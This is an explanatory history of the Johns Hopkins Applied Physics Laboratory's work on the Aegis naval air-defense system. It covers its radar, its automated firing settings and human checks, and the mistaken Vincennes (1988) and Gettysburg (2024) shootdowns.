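# The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Aegis combat system and the lessons of automated air defense

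## What the Applied Physics Laboratory did for Aegis and the Standard Missile

Aegis is the air-defense system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It links a radar, computers, launchers and missiles so that a ship can protect itself and the ships around it, usually an aircraft carrier and its escorts, against aircraft and anti-ship missiles. The first Aegis ship, the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, deployed in 1983. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research laboratory in Maryland that works mainly for the US government, built the experimental radar that the Aegis radar descends from, and it has advised the Navy on the system since 1969. The contractor RCA built Aegis itself, and Lockheed Martin has since taken RCA's place.

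### The course of one engagement

An engagement begins with the ship's main radar, the AN/SPY-1, whose four flat antenna faces are fixed to the superstructure and together cover the sky in every direction. *AEGIS* (Flanagan and Luke, 1981) describes how the radar searches preassigned volumes of space, detects objects and starts a track on each one. A track is the system's running record of an object's position, speed, altitude and assigned identity.

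A radar echo alone does not identify a track. One source of identification is IFF (Identification Friend or Foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a military or civilian code. The crew watches tracks and directs the ship's weapons from a room called the combat information center. If a track counts as hostile, the system assigns a missile to it.

That missile is a Standard Missile, and it is guided in two stages. For most of the flight, the SPY-1 tracks the missile and the target and sends steering commands over a radio link. Near the end, a second radar on the ship, the illuminator, points a beam at the target, and the missile homes on the reflection. Emch explains in *Air Defense for the Fleet* that because each target needs an illuminator only for the short final stage, a ship can keep a succession of missiles in the air and illuminate their targets in turn.

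Aegis can work with a person in the loop, meaning the weapon does not fire until that person acts, or on the loop, meaning it fires unless that person intervenes. Flanagan and Luke wrote in 1981 that the radar permits engagements from detection to interception "without operator intervention". Whether a given ship works that way depends on settings and stored rules that its crew controls.

### From the proximity fuze to a new radar

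Johns Hopkins University set up APL in 1942 to develop the radio proximity fuze, a tiny radar inside an anti-aircraft shell that detonates the shell near a target. In December 1944 the Navy gave APL a contract for a supersonic guided missile. The Terrier, Talos and Tartar families of ship-launched missiles followed, and the Navy later merged Terrier and Tartar into the Standard Missile.

Most of the published record of this work comes from APL's own journal, the *Technical Digest*, and from people who did the work. Emch, for example, joined the laboratory in 1948 and led several of the groups whose history he tells. Such accounts are good evidence of what APL built and how it functioned, but weaker evidence of how much APL's work mattered compared with that of the Navy and the contractors.

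On the early missile ships, sailors watched radar screens, called out what they saw and plotted it by hand. An officer assigned targets to weapons by voice, and other operators then had to find the same target again for the fire-control radar. Emch puts the typical time from first detection to launch at two minutes, in which an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 16 nautical miles. Test aircraft often flew over ships undetected. In a fleet exercise in late 1969, a force that expected an attack from the south missed heavy strikes from the north, although the raiders were visible in the recorded radar signal.

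APL concluded that people should not do this part of the job. It had also looked at whether officers would take advice from a computer. In 1961 and 1962, several Navy commanders each fought a week of simulated air battles under jamming while a computer recommended how to defend the force. Emch, who supervised the experiments, reports that the commanders received the recommendations well, but gives no figures.

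The laboratory's first attempt at a fully integrated system was Typhon, which grew out of a study of future threats that APL completed in 1957, according to Gussow and Prettyman. Typhon's radar steered its beam electronically and passed search and tracking tests aboard a trials ship, USS Norton Sound. The Navy ended the program in 1962 or 1963 (accounts differ). *Radar Development for Air and Missile Defense* (O'Haver, Barker and colleagues, 2018) gives cost as the reason. Emch adds that the Navy needed money to repair its existing missile systems, by then nicknamed the "terrible Ts".

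The Navy immediately tried again, and in 1963 the Chief of Naval Operations asked for an Advanced Surface Missile System. Seven industrial teams proposed designs, and a group under a retired admiral, Frederic Withington, merged their ideas into one baseline in 1965. APL was strongly represented in that group, but so were naval officers, Bell Telephone Laboratories and the competing companies. Flanagan and Sweet, in *AEGIS*, judged that Ticonderoga's architecture was substantially the one the group had chosen.

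Irzinski's *APL Contributions to AEGIS* lists what the group required of the radar. It had to search, establish tracks precise enough to guide a missile and point an illuminator, send guidance commands to the missile, and do these things "fully automatically", even under jamming. Aegis automation began with this requirement, which was narrower than "fully automatically" suggests. It did not include deciding what a track was or whether to shoot at it.

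### AMFAR, the experimental radar

Nobody had yet shown that industry could produce such a radar at a price the Navy would pay. APL built the Advanced Multi-Function Array Radar (AMFAR) on the roof of one of its buildings to reduce that risk. Irzinski dates the program to 1967–1970, while Phillips, in *AEGIS*, dates it to 1964–1969, apparently counting the earlier work on components.

AMFAR was a phased array. An ordinary radar of the period turned a reflector toward its target, whereas a phased array stays still and radiates from many small elements, several thousand in the later SPY-1, each with a phase shifter behind it. If neighboring elements are a distance *d* apart and the wavelength is λ, a phase step of 2π*d* sin θ/λ from each element to the next makes the waves reinforce one another at an angle θ from straight ahead. Changing the phases moves the beam within microseconds, so one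 radar can follow several hundred targets.

Planners were worried about two components, the phase shifters and the transmitter. Existing phase shifters drifted with temperature, and APL found a garnet material that was much less sensitive to it. The transmitter was to combine many medium-power tubes, related to the magnetron in a microwave oven, and a subcontractor developed a suitable tube. The SPY-1 used both the garnet and the tube. RCA's first antenna design also had temperature problems, and the program switched to a design based on APL's phase shifter.

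The harder problem was getting a computer to distinguish aircraft from other echoes. AMFAR's signal processor used pulse compression, which Phillips illustrates with a pulse 100 microseconds long. Without compression, such a pulse spreads an echo over about 15 kilometers of range. If the transmitter changes the pulse's phase in coded steps of 0.2 microseconds, and the processor matches the echo against the same code, the uncertainty shrinks to 0.2 microseconds, or about 30 meters. The matching also filters out random noise, which does not fit the code.

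The laboratory tested automatic tracking in the late summer of 1969, when rain from Hurricane Camille passed near Washington. Returns from weather and land obscured everything else on the raw display. Pulse compression removed the rain returns but not the land returns, and those from nearby ground still overloaded the computer. Blocking detections close to the site allowed automatic tracking farther out, and adding a mode that cancels stationary objects then allowed tracking everywhere.

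Phillips concluded that the operator now had "only to establish zones and doctrine", and that the computer handled the rest more accurately and promptly than a person could. The hurricane pictures, which show aircraft emerging from clutter, support this for detection and tracking. AMFAR did not address the separate problem of identifying whose aircraft they were.

### Simplifying the design and repairing the missile's receiver

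The Secretary of Defense approved engineering development in late 1969, and RCA won the contract that December. APL went from building a prototype to serving as Technical Advisor to the Navy's program management. The approval included an instruction to look for ways to simplify the system, and the Navy assigned that study to APL.

RCA's design called for four transmitters, four antenna faces, two signal processors and two computer control systems, split evenly between the front and back of the ship. APL found that two transmitters would be enough if each served a pair of antennas in turn through a high-power microwave switch. No manufacturer then sold a switch that could handle the power, so APL had several contractors design candidates and tested them under load. APL kept the four antenna faces but merged the two signal processors into one central unit and the control functions into one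 machine, in which several processors shared a memory. A production version of the switch went to sea in Norton Sound, where on May 16, 1974 the RCA-built system automatically detected, tracked and intercepted two drone aircraft.

APL also worked on the Standard Missile's uplink receiver, which picks up steering commands from the SPY-1 in flight. Integration tests had raised doubts about how the receiver would handle jamming or distortion of the radar's waveform. APL bought a receiver and used AMFAR to transmit to it. The receiver proved too sensitive to both conditions, which put at risk the commands that steer the missile until it begins to home on its target. APL then wrote a new signal-processing algorithm, built improved hardware to run it and tested the result with AMFAR again. The changes went into the production missile.

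### Displays for the combat information center

When the Navy first put computers into its combat information centers in the 1960s, ships lost the large vertical boards on which sailors had drawn each aircraft's path, altitude and identity in grease pencil. Emch did not oppose computers, but he thought the new consoles could not show officers as much as the boards had.

The Aegis Display System, with its large shared screens and automated status boards, was an answer to this. According to *APL's Contributions to Aegis Programs* (Wilkinson, 2001), APL originated the concept and built a prototype in the 1970s. In 1987 the laboratory began a series of display experiments aboard ships. The first phase tested color and better graphics on the large screens. The second added reference data, including territorial boundaries and commercial air corridors, so that an officer could see whether an unknown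 track was in a corridor. Wilkinson does not date the second phase or connect it with the Iranian airliner that the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in July 1988. Later phases added data from beyond the horizon and simpler controls, and the design of the large screens now in Aegis ships came from these trials.

### Simulation models, and a tool the fleet did not get

In the late 1970s APL wrote a simulation called FirmTrack to predict how soon the SPY-1 would establish a solid track on a given target. When ship tests began, the predictions for low-flying targets rarely matched the observed results, which varied wildly.

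The cause was layers of temperature and humidity in the air near the sea, which bend radar energy, so that a ship's radar may detect targets far past the normal horizon one day and much less far the next. APL built a second model, later named TEMPER, to calculate this effect, and the Aegis program began paying for the work in 1982. O'Haver and colleagues show results from 20 presentations of similar low-altitude targets, in which the range at which the radar first held a solid track varied by more than a factor of two. Where someone had measured the weather at the time, the models closely reproduced the observed range. This makes them useful for explaining a test afterward, but a crew in action needs to know the range beforehand.

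APL therefore combined weather sensors and both models in a shipboard aid called SEAWASP. In 2001 Wilkinson expected almost every Navy ship to get it. O'Haver and colleagues concede that the Navy never funded its installation on Aegis ships, though parts of the work influenced other tools. In *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, an outside account critical of the Navy rather than APL, Filipoff finds that the fleet has almost none of the most useful sensors. He connects this with the 2016 missile attacks on American warships in the Red Sea. After those attacks, the Navy's tactics center acknowledged environmental effects on its systems that it had not seen before in a live engagement.

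### How the advisory role works

SEAWASP shows the limits of an advisor's power. The Navy program office, which Wayne Meyer ran from 1970, controls the money and makes the decisions. The prime contractor designs, integrates and builds the system. APL checks whether the contractor's design will meet the Navy's technical requirements, points out risks and proposes alternatives. It then tests the alternatives in experiments and passes the results to industry for production.

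*APL Sea Duty with the Surface Fleet*, by McCloskey, a member of APL's staff, follows the preparations for a 1985 trial in which two older ships would fire Standard Missiles using radar data from an Aegis cruiser, USS Yorktown. APL was responsible for the experiment. A contractor drafted the test plan, and about 20 people from APL, the Navy and several companies went through it line by line. Three admirals, a Navy commander, one man from APL and one from the missile's manufacturer then decided whether to go ahead. Naval officers and sailors fired the missiles, and both ships hit their targets.

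The Navy's own laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, also worked on Aegis. Clare's *History of the Aegis Program at Dahlgren* (2018) describes how it joined in the mid-1970s, after a study for Meyer concluded that the government needed lasting technical competence of its own. Meyer distrusted Navy laboratories because, in his experience, they wanted money before they would tell him what they planned to do with it. By 1984 Dahlgren staff were evaluating the tactical computer programs that went to the ships. Clare ran Dahlgren's Aegis division, so this too is an insider's history, and it does not mention APL. The *Technical Digest* alone gives a lopsided picture of who looked after Aegis.

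APL's formal titles vary. For Aegis, Irzinski and Wilkinson both call APL the Technical Advisor, while Constantine (2001), in *Air Defense Systems Department*, uses "System Laboratory and Technical Advisor". For the Standard Missile, Constantine calls APL the "Round-level Technical Development Agent", a round being one complete missile. By December 2015, a Johns Hopkins APL release used "technical direction agent" for Aegis, its ballistic missile defense version and the Standard Missile.

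A technical direction agent has less authority than the title suggests. When the Space Force gave APL the same title in 2026 for a program of space-based interceptors, its *Space Force selects technical direction agent for SBI program* defined the holder as an "independent, conflict-free advisor" whose work lets the government make informed decisions.

In February 2008 the Navy used a modified Aegis ship and a Standard Missile-3 to destroy a failing American satellite. Grant and Montoya (2020), in *Air and Missile Defense*, report that APL ran the final guidance code in its laboratory before the launch and found an error that would have made the mission fail.

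### Cooperative Engagement Capability

The 1985 firing was an early step toward Cooperative Engagement Capability, a faster data network conceived by APL. Ships had long exchanged tracks by data link, but the links were too slow for one ship to routinely guide a missile using another's radar data. The Navy began developing the new network in 1987, with APL as Technical Direction Agent.

Each participating ship or aircraft carries a jam-resistant radio system, which passes radar data to the other units, and a processor, which combines the data from all of them. Every unit processes the same data in the same way, so they all have the same picture, with the same track numbers and identities. A ship can then use data from other units to engage a target that its own radar has lost or never detected. The sharing also means that a wrong identity can spread through the network as easily as a right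 one.

APL demonstrated prototypes on land in 1989 and at sea in 1990, and the system entered service around the turn of the century. Lundy, who managed the program at APL, writes in *Guest Editor's Introduction* (2001) that its display software became the kernel for combat systems in all Aegis ships, and that industry took over production and maintenance.

### The division of work today

APL still works on air and missile defense. Grant and Montoya describe it as the technical direction agent for every variant of the Standard Missile. The laboratory's current web page, *Air and Missile Defense*, lists tests of the AN/SPY-6, the Navy's newer air and missile defense radar, that APL worked on with industry and a Navy directorate. In March 2026 the Navy ordered about $15 million of research on advanced missile systems from APL over three years, according to Govly's *Advanced Missile Systems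 R&D Delivery Order to Johns Hopkins APL* (2026).

The contractor's work differs in kind and scale. Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Wins Another $2.97 Billion Contract To Upgrade Aegis Over Next Decade* reports that the company was reappointed as engineering agent for the ballistic missile defense version of Aegis. In April 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced another contract, to fit Aegis with the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor the US Army already uses. The company will develop, integrate and test the combination.

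## How an Aegis ship is set to fire automatically

A missile that flies just above the waves stays below a ship's radar horizon for most of its flight. The range at which it comes into view is, in kilometers, roughly

*R* = 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂),

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. The factor 4.12 allows for the usual bending of radar waves in the atmosphere, but not for the stronger bending that APL modeled with TEMPER.

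A missile flying 4 meters above the water appears to an antenna at 16 meters when it is about 25 kilometers away. At 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound, it reaches the ship about 82 seconds later, and at 900 meters per second it takes 27 seconds. These heights and speeds are illustrative and describe no particular ship or weapon.

Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, do a similar calculation for a supersonic missile and get 20 seconds. They estimate that a typical manual decision takes 15. Suppose that the ship's own missile also averages 900 meters per second. If the crew launches it 15 seconds after the attacker appears, the missiles meet less than 6 kilometers from the ship, leaving about 6 seconds to check whether the shot worked and fire again. If a computer launches it after 3 seconds, they meet at 11 kilometers, leaving 12 seconds.

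Further shots matter because no single shot is reliable enough. If each shot independently succeeds with probability *P*, then *M* shots stop one attacker with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)^*M*. Prengaman and colleagues raise that figure to the power *N* to get the chance of stopping all *N* attackers. With an assumed *P* of 0.8 and four attackers, one shot at each stops the whole raid 41 percent of the time, two shots 85 percent and three shots 97 percent.

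Even with earlier detection, ships have little time to respond. Phillips's *Battle Group Operations*, an APL article from 1981, considers a missile detected 100 nautical miles away and flying at three times the speed of sound. It arrives in about three minutes. In that time the ships must agree on which of them will fire, complete the whole engagement and, if necessary, launch again, perhaps for several dozen targets at once.

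### Doctrine statements

Aegis crews prepare for automatic firing by writing rules in advance. Each stored rule, called a doctrine statement, sets how the system treats tracks that meet given conditions, such as a range of speeds or altitudes. The Command and Decision computer, which controls the radar and the weapons, compares the tracks with the active statements.

Much of what is public about these rules comes from Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. For the book he visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch.

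An earlier master's thesis by a Navy lieutenant, *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003), supports and extends his account. It lists five kinds of doctrine, only two of which concern firing missiles. IFF doctrine makes the system query aircraft automatically within ranges and bearings that the crew chooses. Identification doctrine labels tracks by their altitude, speed and course, and crews typically use it to pick out airliners, which fly predictably. Drop-track doctrine removes false tracks caused by clutter. Defense Media Network gives the example of a filter that keeps slow-flying seabirds from overloading the computer.

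These housekeeping rules save the crew a lot of work, but they also affect the tactical picture used by people and weapons rules. If an identification rule mislabels a track, a weapons rule that depends on identity can produce the wrong result.

A Navy specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes manually entering doctrine as a way to adjust and select the system's automated reactions.

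### The four settings

Scharre describes four settings for firing missiles. The radar detects and tracks automatically in all four, so "manual" refers only to the engagement. A firing solution is the calculation the system needs before it can launch a missile at a target.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supplies the track and carries out orders | Direct the engagement of that track and order the shot |
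| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Finish the process and decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Takes the engagement further, until the missile is ready to fire | Press the fire button |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the rule | Nothing more, once the rule is active and the weapons are enabled; a person can intervene to stop it |

Despite its name, Auto SM (for Standard Missile) keeps a person in the loop, and only Auto-Special puts the person on the loop. Calfee describes both as Galluch does, though he does not list Semi-Auto among his kinds of doctrine. Their agreement is reassuring, but the two accounts are not fully independent, because Calfee interviewed experts from a San Diego detachment of the training center that Galluch later ran. Public accounts are also vague about exactly which steps separate Semi-Auto from Auto SM.

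A ship can use different settings for different threats at the same time. One statement can apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which may give less warning. The crew can activate statements one at a time or in packages. Some packages are for ordinary conditions, when there is time to examine each threat. Others are for saturation attacks, in which so many missiles arrive together that the operators cannot keep up. Galluch told Scharre that he would group these so that one button activated them all.

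Galluch thought manual control worked well against one or two threats. But a watch team has only ten or twelve people. They may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats when the missiles arrive, so they can miss something. This is a good argument for automatic fire, but the crew then gives up the firing decision just when it has the least attention to spare for supervising the computer.

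### Checks before and after launch

The first check is on the rules themselves. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts doctrine statements to suit the mission, the region and the intelligence on likely threats. The captain approves them. The crew also studies how the statements in a package overlap, because two rules that make sense separately may interact badly.

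When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew tests the rules against the real traffic there to find out whether anything in peacetime would trigger them. The Fire Inhibit Switch, a hardware cutout with a key, makes this safe. When the key is removed, or inserted and showing a red light, no firing voltage can reach the weapons, even if the software sends a firing command. Turning the key until the light goes green allows the weapons to fire.

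Such a test can reveal a rule that would make the ship fire at airliners and fishing boats in an ordinary week. It reveals less about what the rules would do on an unusual day, when a friendly aircraft takes an odd route or a sensor fails.

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain delegates that authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons during a watch. Galluch had 18 years of experience when he took command of a destroyer. He told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing in the Gulf for months without activating weapons doctrine, as long as it was tested and ready.

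A Navy training slide posted by the Federation of American Scientists, *Weapon Posture 1*, describes a similar separation for shipboard weapons in general. According to the slide, tracking and engagement can be automatic at the commander's discretion, but operators must still take some action before a gun or missile can fire. The word "automatic" on a display therefore does not necessarily mean that the ship is about to shoot.

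The last check comes after launch, when the crew can order a missile to destroy itself. The shorter the range, the less time they have to do so. In the illustrative case above, with both missiles flying at 900 meters per second and a launch after 3 seconds, the interceptor is in the air for only about 12 seconds. Someone would have to notice the mistake and press the button within that time.

### The simulator demonstration

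Galluch had a team of qualified sailors demonstrate the settings for Scharre in the training center's simulator, with Galluch playing the captain. The Navy did not let Scharre record the exact commands, but he could report what he saw, and he timed it with his watch.

In the manual shot, a simulated track appeared and Galluch ordered the team to target it. Three sailors worked through the firing solution and called out each step as they completed it. The tactical action officer turned the Fire Inhibit key to green, Galluch gave the order, and a sailor pressed the button. The process took well under a minute. In Semi-Auto, it took less than half as long. The team then fired in Auto SM, but Scharre doesn't give a time for that shot.

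For Auto-Special, the officer again started with the key at red, so the rule was active but nothing could fire. When a track appeared, Galluch ordered the key turned to green, and the missiles launched in what Scharre describes as "only a handful of heartbeats". The officer immediately turned the key back to red. In a final run, the team let the computer fire and then aborted the missile, which disappeared from the radar picture a few seconds after a sailor pushed the button.

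Scharre concluded from this that the sailors respected the automation without trusting it. That seems a fair description of how they had learned to work. It is harder to say how much of this control they would keep in a real saturation attack. In the demonstration, turning the key was in effect a human decision to fire at a track already on the screen. A crew that expected missiles from several directions would presumably have to leave the key at green, and the rule alone would then determine whether the ship fired.

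The timings are also limited because they come from a prepared team dealing with one target at a time. They still show why there is pressure to automate. A manual shot that took 40 seconds would be quick enough for the subsonic missile in the opening example but too slow for the supersonic one.

### One rule and three tracks

Real Aegis rules are secret, so the rule and the track values in this example are invented. Suppose a captain activates an Auto-Special statement that makes the system fire at any track that is not labeled friendly or neutral, is below 300 meters, is moving faster than 200 meters per second, and is on course to pass within 5 kilometers of the ship. Three tracks then appear.

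| What the track record holds | Cruise missile | Airliner on a civil route | Friendly fighter, IFF reply not received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unknown | Neutral | Unknown |
| Altitude | 5 m | 10,000 m | 250 m |
| Speed | 280 m/s | 240 m/s | 220 m/s |
| Closest pass to the ship | 1 km | 3 km | 2 km |
| Result | Fires | Holds fire | Fires |

The cruise missile meets every condition, so the rule works as the captain intended. The airliner is fast enough and will pass close enough, but it fails the altitude and identity conditions. If its transponder failed and its label stayed at "unknown", its altitude would still exclude it. It would lose that protection if the captain removed the altitude limit to cover missiles that dive from a great height.

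The computer applies the rule correctly to the fighter. The aircraft is low, fast and heading toward the ship, perhaps on its way back to the carrier, so only the identity condition could have saved it. The record lists it as "unknown" because a reply never arrived. The fault could lie in the aircraft's transponder, the ship's receiver or the software that attaches replies to tracks, and the rule would produce the same result in each case.

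Requiring a positive hostile identification would protect the fighter, but a cruise missile cannot be expected to identify itself, and the ship might be hit while the crew waited for proof. An aircraft's radar emissions and IFF codes can help identify it, but only if it is transmitting. In his simulation, Calfee gave radar emissions more weight than most IFF codes, reasoning that a pilot can change a code but can hardly fake a radar.

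IFF failures of this kind occur. When USS Gettysburg fired on two Navy fighters in December 2024, on its captain's decision, the sailors on watch did not know the ship's IFF system was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

### APL and automated ship self-defense

The clearest public record of APL's work on automatic firing concerns a system for ships without Aegis. Between 1987 and 1991, engineers from the United States and five allied countries studied a ship defense that would run on automated rules of engagement. No joint program followed, but in 1991 the US Navy began a demonstration called the Quick Reaction Combat Capability. APL developed it with two Navy surface warfare centers and Hughes Aircraft, and was its Technical Direction Agent.

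The demonstration combined data from radars, an infrared sensor and a receiver for enemy radar signals into a single set of tracks, and connected those tracks to a short-range missile and the Phalanx gun under doctrine control. It intercepted simulated anti-ship missiles from the landing ship USS Whidbey Island in June 1993. The production version, the Ship Self-Defense System, first deployed in October 1997. In later tests on an unmanned ship, it ran fully automatically against supersonic targets. Prengaman and colleagues, who worked on the system at APL, call its performance in those tests exceptional.

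Their article describes the drawback of speed as "the chance of an incorrect or false automated engagement decision". APL set an acceptable rate for each type of false action: at most one false alert to the operators every 24 hours, one false recommendation to fire every *x* hours (*x* is classified), one false automatic gun engagement every 10*x* hours, and one false automatic missile engagement every 100*x* hours.

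The software turns these limits into a score. A track's quality score is the base-10 logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of that kind, so if false tracks of a kind appear once a day, a track of that kind scores log 24, or 1.38. Each further detection raises the score and each miss lowers it. By this arithmetic, automatic missile fire needs a score two points higher than a recommendation to fire. Officers can choose a "Sensitive" response instead of a "Normal" one, which lowers the threshold and raises the risk of error.

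This is a careful way to avoid shooting at things that are not there, such as radar clutter or duplicate tracks, but it does little to protect the friendly fighter in the example above. The fighter is a real object, and steady detections would give it an excellent score. Prengaman and colleagues treat attacks on friendly forces as a second, very serious kind of error that calls for automatic identification, but they give no comparable figures for it.

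A published sample doctrine statement authorizes the system to fire two missiles automatically at an air track of unknown identity flying at 500 knots or more. The entry for invalid replies to the military's encrypted IFF query is set to one, apparently so that the system tries the query before it fires. The operator fills in the altitude.

No comparable account of APL's work on Aegis is public. In 1981 Phillips described an APL laboratory, built mainly to support the Aegis program, that developed and validated computer programs and held development models of displays for coordinating a group's air defense. That work is quite different from writing or testing the rules for firing. None of the public accounts of Aegis doctrine credits APL with designing or testing its logic. Unpublished work may exist, and an advisor to the program could well have reviewed the software, but the available evidence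 does not establish either.

### Changes since 2018

No Navy document published since Scharre's book appears to contradict his description of the four settings. Watermolen (2025) writes in *The shield of the fleet*, a publicity article from the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory, that operators select the weapon while the system computes the intercept, and that Aegis automates critical tasks when speed is essential. The article does not mention Auto-Special.

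Watermolen reports that machine learning now speeds up radar processing by helping to separate possible threats from background noise, which is useful against small drones. Watermolen also reports that Dahlgren is working to combine Aegis and the Ship Self-Defense System into one combat system for different types of ship.

The Navy has been repairing the data the rules depend on. Officers who briefed reporters on the Gettysburg investigation said that the IFF software problem extended beyond cruisers to the wider surface fleet. TWZ reported that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis and was still working on them.

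## Two mistaken Aegis engagements: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and a Navy fighter in 2024

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea, and its two crew members survived. Both captains decided to fire because of a wrong identification. The Vincennes's computers held accurate data on the airliner's flight, but the crew misreported it. On the Gettysburg, the equipment that should have identified the fighter was faulty.

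### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In 1988, American warships were escorting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark the year before, and the Navy had since told its captains they could defend their ships without waiting to be shot at. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack over the July 4 weekend. Iran had just moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport its air force shared with airlines.

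Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated the shootdown. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and his superiors' comments on it, called endorsements. His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory analyzed. The tapes record the airliner's path and many of the buttons operators pressed.

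That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, went after the boats and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. The Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the fight. Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai four minutes after the American ships opened fire.

| Iranian time | Airliner's distance (nautical miles) and altitude | Events |
|---|---|---|
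| 10:17 | 47; 900 ft | Radar detects the airliner; an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40; 4,000 ft | First radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34; 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military IFF code; "F-14" spreads through the combat information center |
| 10:21 | 29; 7,000 ft | Vincennes tells the regional commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; the commander agrees but wants a warning first |
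| 10:22 | 20; about 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 to 12; above 11,000 ft | Reports of a descent begin |
| 10:24:05 | 12; about 12,400 ft | The captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10; 12,950 ft | Two Standard Missiles launch |
| 10:24:43 | 8; 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. At 10:20 a round jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles.

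The crew had an airline timetable that listed flight 655 for 9:50, but the airliner left 27 minutes late. The identification supervisor looked at the timetable when the track appeared but did not match the track to flight 655. The Navy had first sent such schedules to its ships in the Gulf only five days earlier.

Vincennes and another frigate, USS Sides, broadcast nine warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. Fogarty thought that the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centers, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. He also found the Navy's standard warnings ambiguous, because a pilot could not be sure which aircraft the ship was calling. Each ship's only radio for the civilian band stayed on the distress frequency and could take an hour to retune, so the crew could not easily call a control tower.

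### The source of the military code

From takeoff until the missiles hit, the airliner's transponder sent code 6760 in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. But the identification supervisor reported code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, and intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s.

He had read it on a panel separate from the main track display. The panel showed IFF replies from one band of distance, called the range gate, which did not follow a track when an operator selected that track. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas but did not move the gate from the airport for almost 90 seconds. During that time, a Mode II reply from any aircraft parked there would have looked like the airliner's. Atmospheric layers were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a reply from the ground could have reached the ship. The Command and Decision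 computer, which matches replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner.

Scharre writes in *Army of None* that an Iranian fighter also took off, while the Navy's history office places the source of the code on the ground. Fogarty's timeline contradicts Scharre. The next aircraft to leave Bandar Abbas was a C-130 military transport, which the ship's radar picked up only around the time the missiles launched, some four minutes after the code appeared. Iranian fighters left the airport more than 20 minutes after the shootdown. Fogarty suggested that a C-130, F-4 or F-14 on the ground had sent the code. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, called a ground source plausible but impossible to verify. The history office therefore has the better account, although nobody has identified the aircraft.

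### The reports of a descent

Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, then began calling out that it was descending and speeding up, although his own console showed a steady climb. He repeated this in every gap on the voice circuit and was eventually yelling. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, though they may not have reached that belief independently.

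The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. This was partly because of how Rogers had organized the watch. He had made his best air-defense officer the adviser, which left a less experienced man, who had not finished qualifying, at the air-warfare coordinator's console. When the system prompted that man to select a weapon, he pressed the wrong button five times. Another operator asked for a guidance radar more than 20 times before getting one.

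A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, proposed that the coordinator had become convinced he was watching an F-14 attack and then unconsciously distorted the data to fit. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty accepted that it may have played a major role, but he also offered simpler explanations. Others might have mistaken the shrinking range the coordinator read out for the altitude, or he might have confused the two numbers on his screen. Memory was also unreliable. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles, but the airliner fell to that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit.

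Fogarty found errors but no culpable conduct, and judged that Rogers had acted prudently given what his crew told him. Crist agreed about Rogers but gave one crew member an administrative censure. A memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense file shows that the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

The endorsements differ on how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield during a battle and ignoring warnings. The captain of Sides, however, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and would not pass close to his ship. One of his sailors thought it was a regular civilian flight. Sides was in less danger than Vincennes, but its crew's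 judgment shows that a different conclusion from Rogers's was possible with the available data.

### Displays and track numbers

Fogarty concluded that Aegis performed excellently and "functioned as designed", but his own findings suggest that the design itself made a mistake likely. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. He had to watch the figures on a small console readout to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, or have someone else do it, and Rogers normally relied on his operators. The screens also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, slightly west of its true center. Rogers considered it suspicious that the airliner was three or four miles off the centerline, although it was well inside the airway.

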